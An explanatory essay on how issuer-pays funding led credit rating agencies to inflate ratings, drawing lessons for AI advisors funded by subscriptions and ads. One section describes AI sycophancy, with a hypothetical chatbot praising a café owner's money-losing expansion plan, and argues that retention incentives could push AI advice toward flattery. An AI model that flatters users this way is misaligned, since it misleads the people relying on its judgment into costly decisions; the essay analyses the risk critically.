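# What credit rating agencies teach about AI advisors paid by their users

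## How credit ratings and AI advice are paid for

A credit rating is a short letter code that expresses an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt in full and on time. Credit rating agencies issue these ratings. S&P, Moody's and Fitch are by far the largest, and they earn most of their rating income from the borrowers they rate. An AI advisor here means a general chatbot or assistant when people ask it to judge their plans, conduct, work or beliefs. Like the rating agencies, the company that makes it often earns money from the people who ask for the judgment.

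### What a rating is

A company or government that wants to borrow from many lenders at once can sell bonds, which are promises to pay interest for some years and then repay the sum borrowed. The seller is called the issuer, and the buyers are investors such as pension funds, insurers, banks and some individuals. An investor choosing among thousands of bonds cannot study every issuer's accounts, and the issuer knows its own finances better than any buyer does. A credit rating agency's analysts examine the issuer, and a committee decides the rating. The agency usually keeps monitoring the bond and changes the rating if the risk changes.

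S&P and Fitch grade borrowers on a scale that runs from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and several grades of C to D, which is for a borrower that has already failed to pay. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of the letter grades, and each step, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. Moody's writes its grades differently (Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on), but its scale is much the same.

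The most important dividing line on the rating scale is between BBB-minus and BB-plus. Bonds rated BBB-minus or higher are "investment grade", as KBRA (2026), a smaller US agency, defines the term in a study of its own ratings. Lower-rated bonds are speculative grade, or "junk". A downgrade from BBB-minus to BB-plus is a single notch, like one from AA to AA-minus, but it can cost the issuer far more because many funds and regulated institutions are barred from holding junk bonds or must set aside extra money if they do.

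Investors accept lower interest on safer bonds, so the issuer has a reason to want a high rating. On a $500 million bond, cutting the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point saves the issuer $1.25 million a year. The investor who buys the bond, in principle, needs an accurate rating instead.

### Structured securities

Payments on an ordinary corporate bond come from one company, while payments on a structured security come from a pool of loans, such as mortgages or car loans. A bank sells the structured security in slices (tranches) that bear losses in a fixed order.

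Suppose a bank pools 100 loans of $1 million each. It sets up a vehicle to own the loans, and the vehicle sells a senior slice of $80 million, a middle slice of $12 million and a bottom slice of $8 million. The bottom slice absorbs the first losses, the middle slice absorbs the next, and the senior slice loses nothing until the other two are gone.

| Loss in the pool | Bottom slice ($8m) loses | Middle slice ($12m) loses | Senior slice ($80m) loses |
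|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $5m | nothing | nothing |
| $15m | $8m | $7m | nothing |
| $30m | $8m | $12m | $10m |

In this way, a bank can make a very safe bond out of rather risky loans, but how safe depends on how likely the loans are to fail together. Suppose that each of 100 loans has a 10 percent chance of failing and that a failed loan returns nothing. Ten loans then fail on average, and the senior slice loses money only if more than 20 do. The chance of that is less than one in a thousand if the loans fail independently, but one in ten if they all fail together or not at all. An agency that rates the senior slice therefore has to estimate how failures cluster, which it can't learn from any borrower's accounts.

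The bank can also move a few million dollars from one slice to another until the agency's model yields the grade the bank wants, while a manufacturer cannot rebuild its business in a week to raise its rating by a notch.

Real deals follow the same pattern with different proportions. Collateralized loan obligations are structured securities built on loans to companies. Egan-Jones (2026), another of the smaller US agencies, put the average cushion beneath their senior slices at 36.1 percent of the pool and the cushion beneath their middle slices at 13.4 percent. The senior slices paid 4.9 percent interest and the middle slices paid 7.0 percent.

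Rating structured securities became a very large business for the agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The US Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* cites press reports that this work brought in 53 percent of Moody's revenue in the first quarter of 2007.

### From a book for investors to a fee for issuers

Investors originally paid for credit ratings. In April 1909 John Moody, a publisher of financial manuals, began selling a volume that gave letter grades to most listed US railroad bonds. He did not charge the railroads. Railroads dominated the bond market at the time, and corporate debt had grown from $2 billion in 1880 to $15 billion in 1910, about half of a year's national output.

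Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied how Moody's book affected bond prices. Moody worked mostly from published accounts, so a patient reader could have reproduced most of his grades. Yet when he graded a bond lower than its market price had implied, its yield (the return that buyers demand) rose by about 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Rated bonds also became cheaper to trade as the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Within a few months, the financial press was printing tables comparing the yields of bonds with the same grade.

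No law or regulation referred to ratings in 1909, so legal compulsion cannot explain these effects. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that simple letters helped less-informed investors digest facts that were public but tedious to work through, though they lack the data to test this directly. Their findings show that investor-paid ratings could be both influential and saleable, but the study has no issuer-paid ratings from the same years for comparison, so it does not show that Moody's grades were good because investors paid.

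For about six decades, bond buyers paid for credit ratings, an arrangement called investor-pays. In 1970 Moody's began charging the borrowers whose bonds it rated, an arrangement called issuer-pays. S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974, and the gap between the two changes later let researchers compare the arrangements.

Several pressures pushed the agencies that way. Photocopiers had become cheap, and one subscriber could copy a page of the manual for a dozen colleagues. Even without a copier, a subscriber could read out a rating over the phone. Moody's letters had been useful in 1909 because they were brief, but their brevity also made them hard to charge for. Investors who had never subscribed could learn the rating and act on it, and an agency that spent more on analysis could not bill them.

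Meanwhile, issuers had gained a reason to pay for ratings. Regulators had been writing ratings into their rules since the 1930s. In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade, so an issuer that wanted to sell to banks needed a rating, regardless of what the banks thought of the agency's analysis. The 1970 bankruptcy of the railroad company Penn Central gave issuers another reason, because it frightened lenders who had assumed that large borrowers were sound.

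It is hard to say how much each of these pressures mattered. The banking rule had been in force for more than thirty years before Moody's changed its business, so regulation alone explains the timing poorly, and copying explains it better.

### Legal reliance and today's market

The best-known of the rules came just after the switch, in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began using ratings in its net capital rule. That rule requires brokerage firms to keep a cushion of liquid assets, and it allowed a smaller cushion against highly rated bonds. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), SEC staff decided that the ratings of S&P, Moody's and Fitch were used nationally, and the three became "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", or NRSROs. The SEC never defined the term or explained how another agency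 might qualify, and it added only four more between 1975 and 2000. Congress passed a law to reform the system in 2006, and the SEC began formally registering agencies the following year.

After the financial crisis, Congress reversed its policy of relying on credit ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 directed federal agencies to remove them from their rules. Ratings kept much of their influence, partly because investment funds write them into their own mandates and partly because the directive did not cover state governments, which regulate insurance in the United States. SEC staff (2025) noted that insurers still commonly use ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold against an investment. Some of these are private ratings, which the agency shows only to the issuer or to chosen investors. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings on insurers'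 investments.

According to the same staff report, ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024. The SEC's *Order Granting Registration of Clasificadora de Riesgo Pacific Credit Rating S.A.C* (2026) added another in January 2026, and the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* now lists registration orders for eleven current agencies. That number overstates the competition, because S&P, Moody's and Fitch took 91.9 percent of the industry's revenue in 2023, down from 94.1 percent in 2020. Over sixteen years of open registration, their share of all outstanding ratings fell by less than five points, from 98.8 percent in 2007 to 94.15 percent at the end of 2023.

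The three have smaller shares in two parts of the market. They accounted for about 59 percent of outstanding ratings of insurance companies, and A.M. Best, an agency that has traditionally focused on insurers, had more than any of them. They accounted for about 67 percent of ratings of structured securities, where issuers have a real choice of agencies. In 2023 banks sold 26 US "conduit" deals, which pool mortgages on many commercial buildings. Fitch and KBRA rated all 26. Moody's and S&P rated 13 each, and DBRS, a medium-sized agency that had rated nine such deals the year before, rated none.

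The issuer-pays model also ties an agency's income to how much issuers borrow. In the first half of 2024, rating revenue rose by 35 percent at Moody's, to $2.0 billion, and by 31 percent at S&P, to $2.2 billion. Both parent companies attributed the growth largely to a surge in new debt. Moody's *2024 Annual Report* lists $6 trillion of rated debt for the full year and total revenue of $7.1 billion, which includes the company's separate analytics business.

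The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them, so the commission cannot check whether the ratings are any good. Its staff examine whether agencies follow their own procedures and manage their conflicts of interest. The staff say registration with the SEC is not a "seal of approval".

### How AI advice earns money

Chatbot companies earn money most directly through subscriptions, rather than by charging users for each verdict. OpenAI began selling a paid version of ChatGPT in February 2023 for $20 a month, and its rivals Anthropic and Google later set similar prices. At that price, a subscriber brings in $240 over a year, but only $60 if they leave after three months. Income therefore depends heavily on retention, the share of users who come back or keep paying.

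Advertising earns companies revenue from users who pay little or nothing. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT among US users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan, then $8 a month. Advertisers are the customers here, but they buy users' attention, so the company still gains when people return often and stay long.

Business contracts are more varied. An employer may buy access for its staff at a price per person, or a software company may rent a model and pay for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model reads or writes. These arrangements can make the seller's income depend less on pleasing the user. For example, a firm that uses an assistant to check its contracts loses money if the assistant praises bad ones. But a software company that builds a coaching or companionship app on a rented model has to keep its own subscribers,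 so its income may still depend on pleasing them.

In all of these arrangements, a single answer earns the provider almost nothing, and the user pays the same for a harsh judgment as for a kind one. Any influence payment has on the answers must therefore act more slowly than a rating fee does, through users' decisions to return or cancel and through training that draws on their approval.

Such a pull could lead to sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Suppose a café owner tells a chatbot that her café has lost money every month for a year, that she plans to put her remaining savings of $60,000 into a second one, and that she would like an honest opinion. A sycophantic chatbot would praise her courage, call the plan a bold way to reach more customers and offer to help with names. It should instead ask why the first café loses money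 and whether the second would lose it for the same reason. It can be just as friendly when asking these questions, and agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. One useful check is to present the same plan as a stranger's. If the chatbot then warns about the losses, its first answer depended partly on whose plan it was.

Credit ratings and AI advice are comparable because both are often paid for by the party hoping for a favorable judgment. Rating agencies have worked under this arrangement for half a century, through several attempts at reform. The questions to test are whether the payments actually biased the ratings, whether anything similar happens to AI advice, and which of the remedies tried on rating agencies could work on companies whose customers are their users.

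## How the wish for business can raise a rating

A rating fee is small compared with the debt it helps to sell. *Credit rating industry* (Jeon and Lovo, 2013), a survey of research on the agencies, puts the usual fee for rating a new long-term corporate bond at four or five basis points of the sum borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 for a ten-year, $200 million bond. The terms on which an agency earns this fee tempt it more than the amount does.

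### From first inquiry to published grade

The legal scholar John Coffee described those terms to Congress in 2008. The issuer pays one fee for a consultation, in which the agency explains its model and indicates the likely grade. It pays a second fee for the rating itself only if it still wants one after the consultation. An issuer that dislikes the preliminary grade, or shadow rating, can decline to go ahead, and investors never learn what the grade was. The agency then loses the second fee and perhaps the issuer's next deal.

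Analysts who want to avoid that outcome have some discretion. They may adjust the figure a rating model produces to account for whatever the model leaves out. They need this freedom because the models are crude, but it also lets them reach the grade the issuer hopes for. In the ratings of structured securities that Griffin and Tang studied, such adjustments were frequent and tended to go upward.

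An agency can also change its rating method, which affects every deal of the same kind. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) cites an internal message from an SEC staff examination of the agencies. In it, a senior manager explained that the team rating collateralized debt obligations (CDOs, which pool debts from many issuers) had disagreed with a colleague "because they believed it would negatively impact business".

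A case at Moody's shows how hard it can be to tell a sound change of method from a convenient one. The company found an error in its model for eleven complex securities, and correcting it would have lowered their triple-A ratings to the double-A range. At about that time, Moody's was revising its method for rating these securities. It denied that it had changed the method to mask the error, but an internal investigation by a law firm found that analysts had considered factors that should not affect a rating.

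Consulting gave the agencies another reason to keep issuers happy. While an issuer was still structuring a deal, an agency would assess, for a fee, what rating it might get. Bolton and colleagues compare this to a teacher who hands out the exam questions in advance and explains how to answer them. The SEC later barred agencies from consulting on matters related to their ratings.

### Shopping and catering

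Suppose an issuer asks three agencies to rate a bond, gets BBB, BBB-plus and A-minus, and publishes only the A-minus. This is called rating shopping, and every agency has still given its honest opinion. In rating catering, the first agency would instead raise its own rating from BBB to A-minus because it fears losing the fee. An agency has more reason to cater when it knows that the issuer can shop.

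Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) showed that ratings shopping can inflate published ratings even when no agency caters to issuers. Suppose a bond deserves an A and each agency's judgment is off by a random amount. The errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one notch. A single agency is then right on average.

Suppose an issuer asks two agencies with independent errors and publishes the higher rating. The higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. That average is still correct in expectation, but the gap is 1.13 notches on average, so the published rating is on average 0.56 notches too high. If the issuer asks three agencies and publishes the highest rating, the average error rises to 0.85 notches.

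This bias grows in proportion to the agencies' errors. If their errors had a standard deviation of only a fifth of a notch, the best of three ratings would be 0.17 notches too high on average, which is hardly enough to make shopping worthwhile. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why issuers paid for ratings from the 1970s onward but no upward bias was obvious until much later. Agencies mostly agreed about simple bonds, but they had more room to disagree about complex structured securities, which gave issuers different ratings to choose from.

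An issuer can shop for ratings and still publish several. If it asks three agencies and drops the lowest rating, the two it publishes are on average 0.42 notches too high. Jeon and Lovo cite a study of CDOs in which more than 80 percent of the slices had two or three ratings, and they infer that shopping was present but not pervasive. That inference is stronger for the slices with three ratings than for those with two.

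Investors could correct for the bias if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked. But Brian Clarkson, a former president of Moody's rating business, acknowledged that the market could not tell which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

### The reputation argument

Agencies reply that inflated ratings would ruin them. S&P told the SEC in 2002 that its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence" in its credibility. Lynch (2009), in *Deeply and Persistently Conflicted*, calls this the reputation defense. It has some force, because issuers have little reason to buy ratings that investors ignore. But the agency is certain to collect its fee now, and an inflated rating hurts its reputation only later, if investors find out.

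Whether reputation is enough therefore depends on the amounts involved, which Bolton and colleagues model explicitly in *The Credit Ratings Game*. The 2009 version already contains the condition for truthful rating, though the *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2012.

In the model, half of all investments are good and never default. The other half are bad and default with probability *p*. The agency examines an investment and receives a private signal, good or bad, which is right with probability *e* (more than one half but less than one). It then reports "Good" or "Bad". It earns the rating fee *φ* only if the issuer buys the report for publication, and no issuer buys a "Bad" report.

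If an investment with a "Good" rating defaults, investors learn which signal the agency received. They forgive an honest mistake, but if the agency lied, they ignore all its later reports, and it loses its future profits, worth *ρ* today.

Consider an agency that has just received a bad signal. An honest report earns nothing now and keeps *ρ* safe. A false "Good" earns *φ*, but the investment really is bad with probability *e* and then defaults with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *e* × *p* × *ρ*. Bolton and colleagues' first result follows:

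- If *φ* > *e* × *p* × *ρ*, the agency always reports "Good".
- If *φ* < *e* × *p* × *ρ*, the agency reports the truth.

In an invented example, the signal is right 80 percent of the time and the agency loses 4 if it is exposed. In a boom, a quarter of bad investments default, so investors catch a lie with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. In a slump, half of them default, so the probability rises to 0.4.

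| | Chance that investors catch the lie | Expected loss | Agency's choice at a fee of 1 | Agency's choice at a fee of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 0.2 | 0.8 | inflates | inflates |
| Slump | 0.4 | 1.6 | tells the truth | inflates |

When the fee is 1, the agency lies in the boom and tells the truth in the slump, even though it has the same reputation at stake in both. When the fee is 2, it lies in both the boom and the slump.

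The model assumes that after a default investors can always tell a lie from a mistake, which favors the argument that reputation keeps agencies honest. Elamin (2012), in *Believe Only What You See*, drops this assumption. If investors can never verify a rating, there is no stable outcome in which the agency reveals what it knows. If they can verify it with some probability, reputation can keep the agency fully honest. Elamin argues that this difference explains why ratings worked in the bond market and failed for structured securities.

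The model also treats the agency as a single decision-maker, although the staff who bring in the fees may have left before the damage appears. In December 2006, a manager who worked on CDO ratings wrote in an email that he hoped he and his colleagues would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Lynch uses the line as an epigraph. The email illustrates how a firm's long-term interest can fail to restrain its staff, though one email can't establish how common the attitude was.

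### Booms, trusting investors and large clients

Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, partly because fewer bad investments default, as in the example. A boom may also make investors less careful. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Trusting investors need not be foolish. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on how the fund's bonds perform has little reason to check a rating.

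The share of trusting investors determines how much an issuer will pay for an inflated rating. Using the boom figures above, suppose a bond pays 100 if it survives and nothing if it defaults. It is worth 87.5 to an investor without a rating and 95 to one who believes a "Good" rating. In the model, every investor buys one unit of an unrated bond. Trusting investors buy two units of a bond rated "Good", while sophisticated investors who know that the agency always says "Good" refuse to pay the higher price.

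If 40 percent of investors are trusting, the issuer sells 0.8 units per investor at 95 and takes in 76, so it would do better with no rating. If half are trusting, the issuer takes in 95, and the rating is worth 7.5 per investor. At 60 percent, the rating is worth 26.5. A fairly small rise in trust can thus more than triple the largest fee an agency can charge for an inflated rating.

The prospect of future business also discourages inflated ratings, since an agency that expects years of brisk business has more to lose. The 2010 version of *The Credit Ratings Game* adds a second period, so that the loss from exposure equals that period's profits. The agency then inflates in the first period unless the second counts for more than 1/(*e* × *p*) times as much, which is five times with the boom figures. Inflation is therefore most tempting late in a boom, when defaults are still rare but little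 future business remains to protect. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, also let the value of reputation vary with fees, default rates and competition for analysts, and they too conclude that ratings are less accurate in booms.

As the table's last column shows, large clients matter because they put more fee income at stake, while the agency would lose no more if exposed. A few clients dominated the structured securities business. In the SEC's sample, twelve arrangers, mostly banks, accounted for 80 percent of the deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and eleven accounted for 92 percent of the CDO deals built on them. An agency that disappointed one of these arrangers risked losing fees on many later deals.

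In a 2008 survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 11 percent of 1,940 respondents said they had seen an agency change a rating under outside pressure. They may have misread the agency's motives, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often catering occurred.

### What competition changes

An issuer that may hide either of two ratings can use the second agency to its own advantage, even though two ratings should give investors more information than one. If each agency's signal is right 80 percent of the time, one honest agency rates 20 percent of bad investments as good. With two honest agencies judging independently, at least one makes that mistake for 36 percent of bad investments. The issuer then publishes only the mistaken "Good" and sells to trusting investors at too high a price. Bolton and colleagues prove that, with enough trusting investors, two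 truthful agencies serve the market worse than one.

The harm in this result comes from issuers shopping for ratings. Competition reduces the reward for catering to issuers, because a second "Good" adds less to the bond's price than the first, and each agency can charge less for it. But each competitor probably has less future profit to lose than a monopolist. In the model, two truthful agencies rank above a single agency that inflates its ratings, so the result isn't a general argument for monopoly.

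*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) gives another reason to doubt that a monopoly would be safe. The agency in its model has no competitor, yet reputation keeps it honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. Otherwise it sometimes inflates ratings, and always does so once its reputation is good enough. A better reputation makes its high ratings more valuable to issuers, so the agency can build trust with accurate ratings and then profit from inflated ones.

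Competition can distort ratings even when no agency is trying to please an issuer. In Mariano's (2008) model, an agency cares only about its reputation and may disregard its private information to protect that reputation. A monopolist can become too cautious and issue too many bad ratings. Competition makes agencies bolder, which can lead them to issue too many good ratings.

In practice, competing agencies do not always lower their standards. When S&P began rating insurers, which only A.M. Best had rated before, it applied stricter standards than A.M. Best did, according to a study that Jeon and Lovo cite.

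### Rules that create demand for high ratings

A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds acts like a trusting investor even if its manager distrusts the rating agency, because the rating determines which bonds it can buy. Jeon and Lovo describe a "regulatory license" view, on which issuers buy ratings mainly because high ratings spare investors the costs that regulation attaches to low ones. On this view, a rating can be worth paying for even if it contains no information.

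Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) built a model in which ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat those investors. If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency earns more by giving out high ratings that help investors get around the rules than by investigating issuers.

Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, question whether issuer payment is the main problem. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay, except for a distortion that arises because issuers can hide ratings they dislike. They instead blame regulators' reliance on ratings. The two explanations are compatible, since an issuer will offer more for a high rating when regulation makes it more valuable.

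Rules can also weaken the penalty for getting ratings wrong. The large agencies remained powerful after the financial crisis badly damaged their reputations, partly because many buyers still needed their ratings. In the invented example, suppose this demand would preserve half of the agency's future profits after exposure. Exposure would then cost the agency 2 instead of 4, and its expected loss from inflating a rating in a slump would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. That is less than its fee of 1, so the agency would now inflate ratings in a slump too.

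## The evidence that agencies inflated ratings

By early 2010, the agencies had downgraded to junk 93 percent of the AAA subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91 percent of those issued in 2007. Senator Levin gave these figures at a Senate hearing on the agencies' role in the financial crisis (Levin 2010, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). We can't tell from these figures why the ratings were wrong, because an honest agency that failed to foresee the fall in US house prices would have had to make many of the same downgrades.

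To show that an agency inflated a rating, a researcher needs an estimate of the rating the bond would otherwise have received. Researchers have based that estimate on the agency's own model, its standards in earlier years, its treatment of smaller clients and its competitors' ratings. Most of these comparisons show ratings that were too high, but far fewer can separate the effect of the fee from other causes.

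### Ratings above the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs that banks issued between 1997 and 2007. They used the files of one of the three big agencies, which they do not name.

An agency's CDO model simulates thousands of possible futures for the pool and counts how much of it fails in each. The agency also sets a limit on how often a AAA security may default. At Fitch, for example, the limit over seven years was 0.08 percent. If the pool loses more than 30 percent of its value no more often than that, the top 70 percent of the deal can be AAA. Griffin and Tang compared this model share with the share that the agency actually rated AAA. Griffin and Tang gave the detailed figures in the 2009 version of the study:

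| CDOs | AAA share from the model | Added by the agency | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 916 deals | 63.4% | 12.1 points | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the lowest model shares | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model shares | about 85% | about zero | 85.3% |

The agency increased the AAA share in 84 percent of the deals, and by the most where its model was least favorable. As a result, deals with very different risks ended up with AAA slices of similar size.

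Griffin and Tang tested several legitimate reasons for adding to the AAA share, such as an experienced manager or an insurer that guarantees part of the deal, but these explained almost none of the additions. By July 2009, the agency had also downgraded deals with large additions more heavily than other deals. If the analysts had seen strengths that the model missed, the deals with large additions should have held up better than the model implied.

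In the same files, more than 90 percent of the AAA securities before April 2007 met only the default limit that the agency published for AA. From about April 2007, new deals began to meet the AAA limit, but later reports on older deals still used the looser one. Griffin and Tang searched the agency's publications and found no announcement of a change. Counting both this departure and the earlier one, they estimate that the average AAA slice had only as much protection as a BBB rating required.

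The 12.1-point gap is very large, and it measures how far the agency used its discretion in the issuers' favor. But the files contain no data on fees, so the gap doesn't show why the agency did this. Griffin and Tang also concede that some unobserved feature of the deals could explain the pattern.

Griffin and Tang's companion study, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), offers evidence about motive by comparing two departments of a single agency that had different financial incentives. The ratings division rated new deals, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards. For the same CDOs, the ratings division made more favorable assumptions, and the deals it favored most were more likely to be downgraded later. Under the surveillance department's procedures, about one CDO in five would have had at least one AAA slice that failed a key test.

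Neither changes in the pool between the two reports nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the difference, so the study attributes the leniency to the department that handled new business. However, both departments worked for a company that issuers paid, and the comparison would not reveal any bias they shared.

### Falling standards for mortgage securities

*MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) examines whether the agencies kept the same standards over time. It covers 3,144 deals backed by subprime or "Alt-A" mortgages from 2001 to 2007, close to 90 percent of all such deals, with data on 12.1 million individual loans. Alt-A borrowers had better credit than subprime borrowers but often supplied little proof of income.

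They measured strictness by the size of the cushion beneath the AAA slices, as a share of the deal. It averaged 17.6 percent in subprime deals and 6.9 percent in Alt-A deals. A riskier pool needs a larger cushion, so the researchers first had to estimate risk from what an analyst could have known at the time. They built a simple model of mortgage default from facts such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house and recent local house prices. For each half-year's deals, they fitted the model only to data that ended three months earlier, so its estimates could not draw on knowledge of the crash.

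From 2005, the predicted default rate on new deals rose steeply, but the cushions against losses barely changed. Adjusted for risk, the subprime cushion shrank by 13 percentage points between the first quarter of 2005 and the second quarter of 2007, and the Alt-A cushion shrank by 3 points. On a $500 million subprime deal, a 13-point drop means $65 million less protection.

About half of the decline came from the agencies' failure to allow for a slowdown in house price growth, which makes default more likely. An agency could defend that half by saying that it looks past short-term swings in the housing market. But the agencies also failed to increase the cushions enough as the quality of the loans themselves worsened, and they had the data to see it.

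The decline in standards coincided with the peak in new deals, which fits theories that agencies inflate ratings when business is brisk. But the same study finds that standards became stricter from 2001 to 2004, when the market was already growing fast, which those theories don't obviously predict. The researchers call their results "not conclusive" on the role of incentives. The study measures the fall in standards well, but it can't show how much of the fall was due to fees, because all the issuers were paying the agencies throughout.

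### Better ratings for bigger clients

If fees influenced ratings, the agencies should have favored the clients who paid them the most. In each year from 2000 to 2006, the ten largest issuers sold between 55 and 68 percent of new private mortgage deals. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) compared their securities with those of small issuers.

The researchers first looked at the share of each deal that the agencies rated AAA. An issuer with a tenth of the market had about 1.5 to 2 percentage points more of each deal rated AAA than a very small issuer did, but the difference disappeared when they compared each issuer only with itself in other years. The share is a poor measure of inflated ratings, because a favored issuer may respond by putting worse loans into its deals.

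He and colleagues therefore examined the yields that investors demanded. An investor who suspects that a large issuer's AA security is really an A will demand a higher yield. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, securities from large issuers paid yield spreads about 10 percent higher than similar securities with the same ratings from small issuers, or some 15 basis points on an average spread of 147. In calmer years there was no significant difference. Investors were right to be suspicious, because by April 2009 the prices of the large issuers' boom-year securities had fallen by about 10 percentage points more than those of the small issuers.

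Large issuers may instead have supplied worse loans in ways that neither analysts nor researchers could observe, in which case the agencies missed the problem rather than favoring big clients. The six largest issuers of 2006, including Countrywide and Lehman Brothers, all failed in the crisis. Their failures may also have depressed the prices of their securities, but can't explain the yields investors had demanded years earlier. The comparison also leaves out any inflation that benefited large and small issuers equally. At most, it shows that the extra 15 basis points came from being a big client in a boom.

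Investors who charged extra for doubtful ratings seem to have corrected only partly for the inflation. In *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market*, Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2011) found that prices followed ratings closely even after controlling for the features of the loans, and more closely than the later defaults justified.

### What the agencies' staff wrote

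Internal messages from S&P and Moody's, collected in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), are more direct evidence of intentions than prices and cushions. In August 2004, an S&P employee arranged a meeting on changing the criteria for some CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". In March 2005, another wrote that S&P could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if it had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". The same employee acknowledged that several lower grades needed more protection because too many of those securities had already been downgraded.

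The second message fits the account of Frank Raiter, who headed S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005. Ashcraft and colleagues summarize his evidence to the subcommittee, *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (Raiter, 2010), as saying that S&P repeatedly delayed an improved model and never fully adopted it. Raiter argued that the model's larger cushions would have made the worst subprime and Alt-A deals unprofitable to issue.

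Other messages are evidence against inflation. In June 2005, an S&P employee warned colleagues that bending the criteria to win a deal put the entire franchise at risk, which is the same argument about reputation that the agencies made. Moody's told a Merrill Lynch banker that its analysis was independent of its fees, according to a longer version of their exchange that Levin told the hearing had turned up the day before. The banker had accepted a Moody's fee on the understanding that the two sides would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings", which sounds like a purchase when read without Moody's reply.

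Investigators chose these messages from millions of emails, more than two million in the SEC's examination alone. The messages prove that commercial pressure reached the people who set the criteria, but they can't establish how often those people gave in or by how many notches they inflated ratings.

### Error, bad data, shopping, or no great harm?

After the mass downgrades of 2007, a Moody's managing director wrote that the company's errors made it look incompetent, or as if it had "sold our soul to the devil for revenue, or a little bit of both". The errors may have come from both incompetence and the pursuit of revenue.

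Some of the rating errors were honest mistakes. Most banks, investors and regulators also failed to expect a national fall in house prices. The CDO model in Griffin and Tang's study was ordinary too. When they ran a standard textbook simulation on the same inputs, its results had a 0.82 correlation with the agency's. They also found signs of carelessness. The agency's files contained exactly the same simulated losses at all 19 grades for 27 very different CDOs, which would be nearly impossible if someone had modeled each pool.

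A faulty model explains why every rating that relied on it was wrong, but not why the agency added AAA securities beyond the model's results, or why two departments of one agency made different assumptions about the same deals. Carelessness is also partly linked to the fee, because an agency that is paid whether or not its staff have time to check a deal has less reason to hire. According to Levin, both S&P and Moody's were short of staff in these years despite record profits, and each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities over 2006 and 2007.

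Bad loan data excuses some ratings more than others. Many borrowers and brokers overstated incomes, and an agency could hardly calculate the right cushion from false figures. But the agencies knew which loans came without proof of income. Ashcraft and colleagues found that deals with many such loans did worse than others with the same cushions, even after accounting for other measurable risks. This was true of deals from the early years as well as the boom, so the agencies had time to learn from it. The finding also fits Skreta and Veldkamp's argument that ratings are most inflated where a security is hardest to judge.

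Rating shopping could have raised published ratings without any dishonesty, and there is some evidence that it happened. In He and colleagues' data, securities below AAA with a single rating had yield spreads roughly 7 to 9 percent higher than those with ratings from all three agencies, perhaps because investors suspected that the issuer had hidden a worse opinion. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that the few subprime deals with only one rating performed badly.

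Shopping might also produce the pattern that Griffin and Tang found. If an agency's adjustments were random, issuers would tend to hire it when the adjustment went up and reject it when the adjustment went down, so most recorded adjustments would be upward. This explanation is less plausible for deals that several agencies rated, since an issuer that publishes every agency's opinion has little left to hide, yet those deals received upward adjustments about as large as the others did. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) also found that agencies tended to adjust upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which an agency giving only its own opinion would have had no reason to do.

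The agencies' defenders also argue that the ratings did their job. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* tracked the securities' actual payments and found that AAA mortgage securities had lost a total of 2.3 percent on average by 2013. AAA subprime securities did particularly well, and the study calls the misrating of AAA securities modest. These findings are compatible with Levin's figures, which count downgrades rather than losses. A downgrade to junk means the agency now thinks some loss is fairly likely, but the loss may turn out to be small.

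A loss of 2.3 percent is still well above what a AAA rating implied. According to Levin, AAA investments had historically had an expected loss below 0.05 percent, and even BBB investments below 1 percent. The comparison exaggerates the error, because one terrible decade isn't a fair test of an average. We also can't judge CDOs by the losses on mortgage securities, because CDOs often consisted of the riskier slices of many mortgage deals. In Griffin and Tang's data, only 36.9 percent by value of the CDO securities initially rated AAA still had that rating in July 2009.

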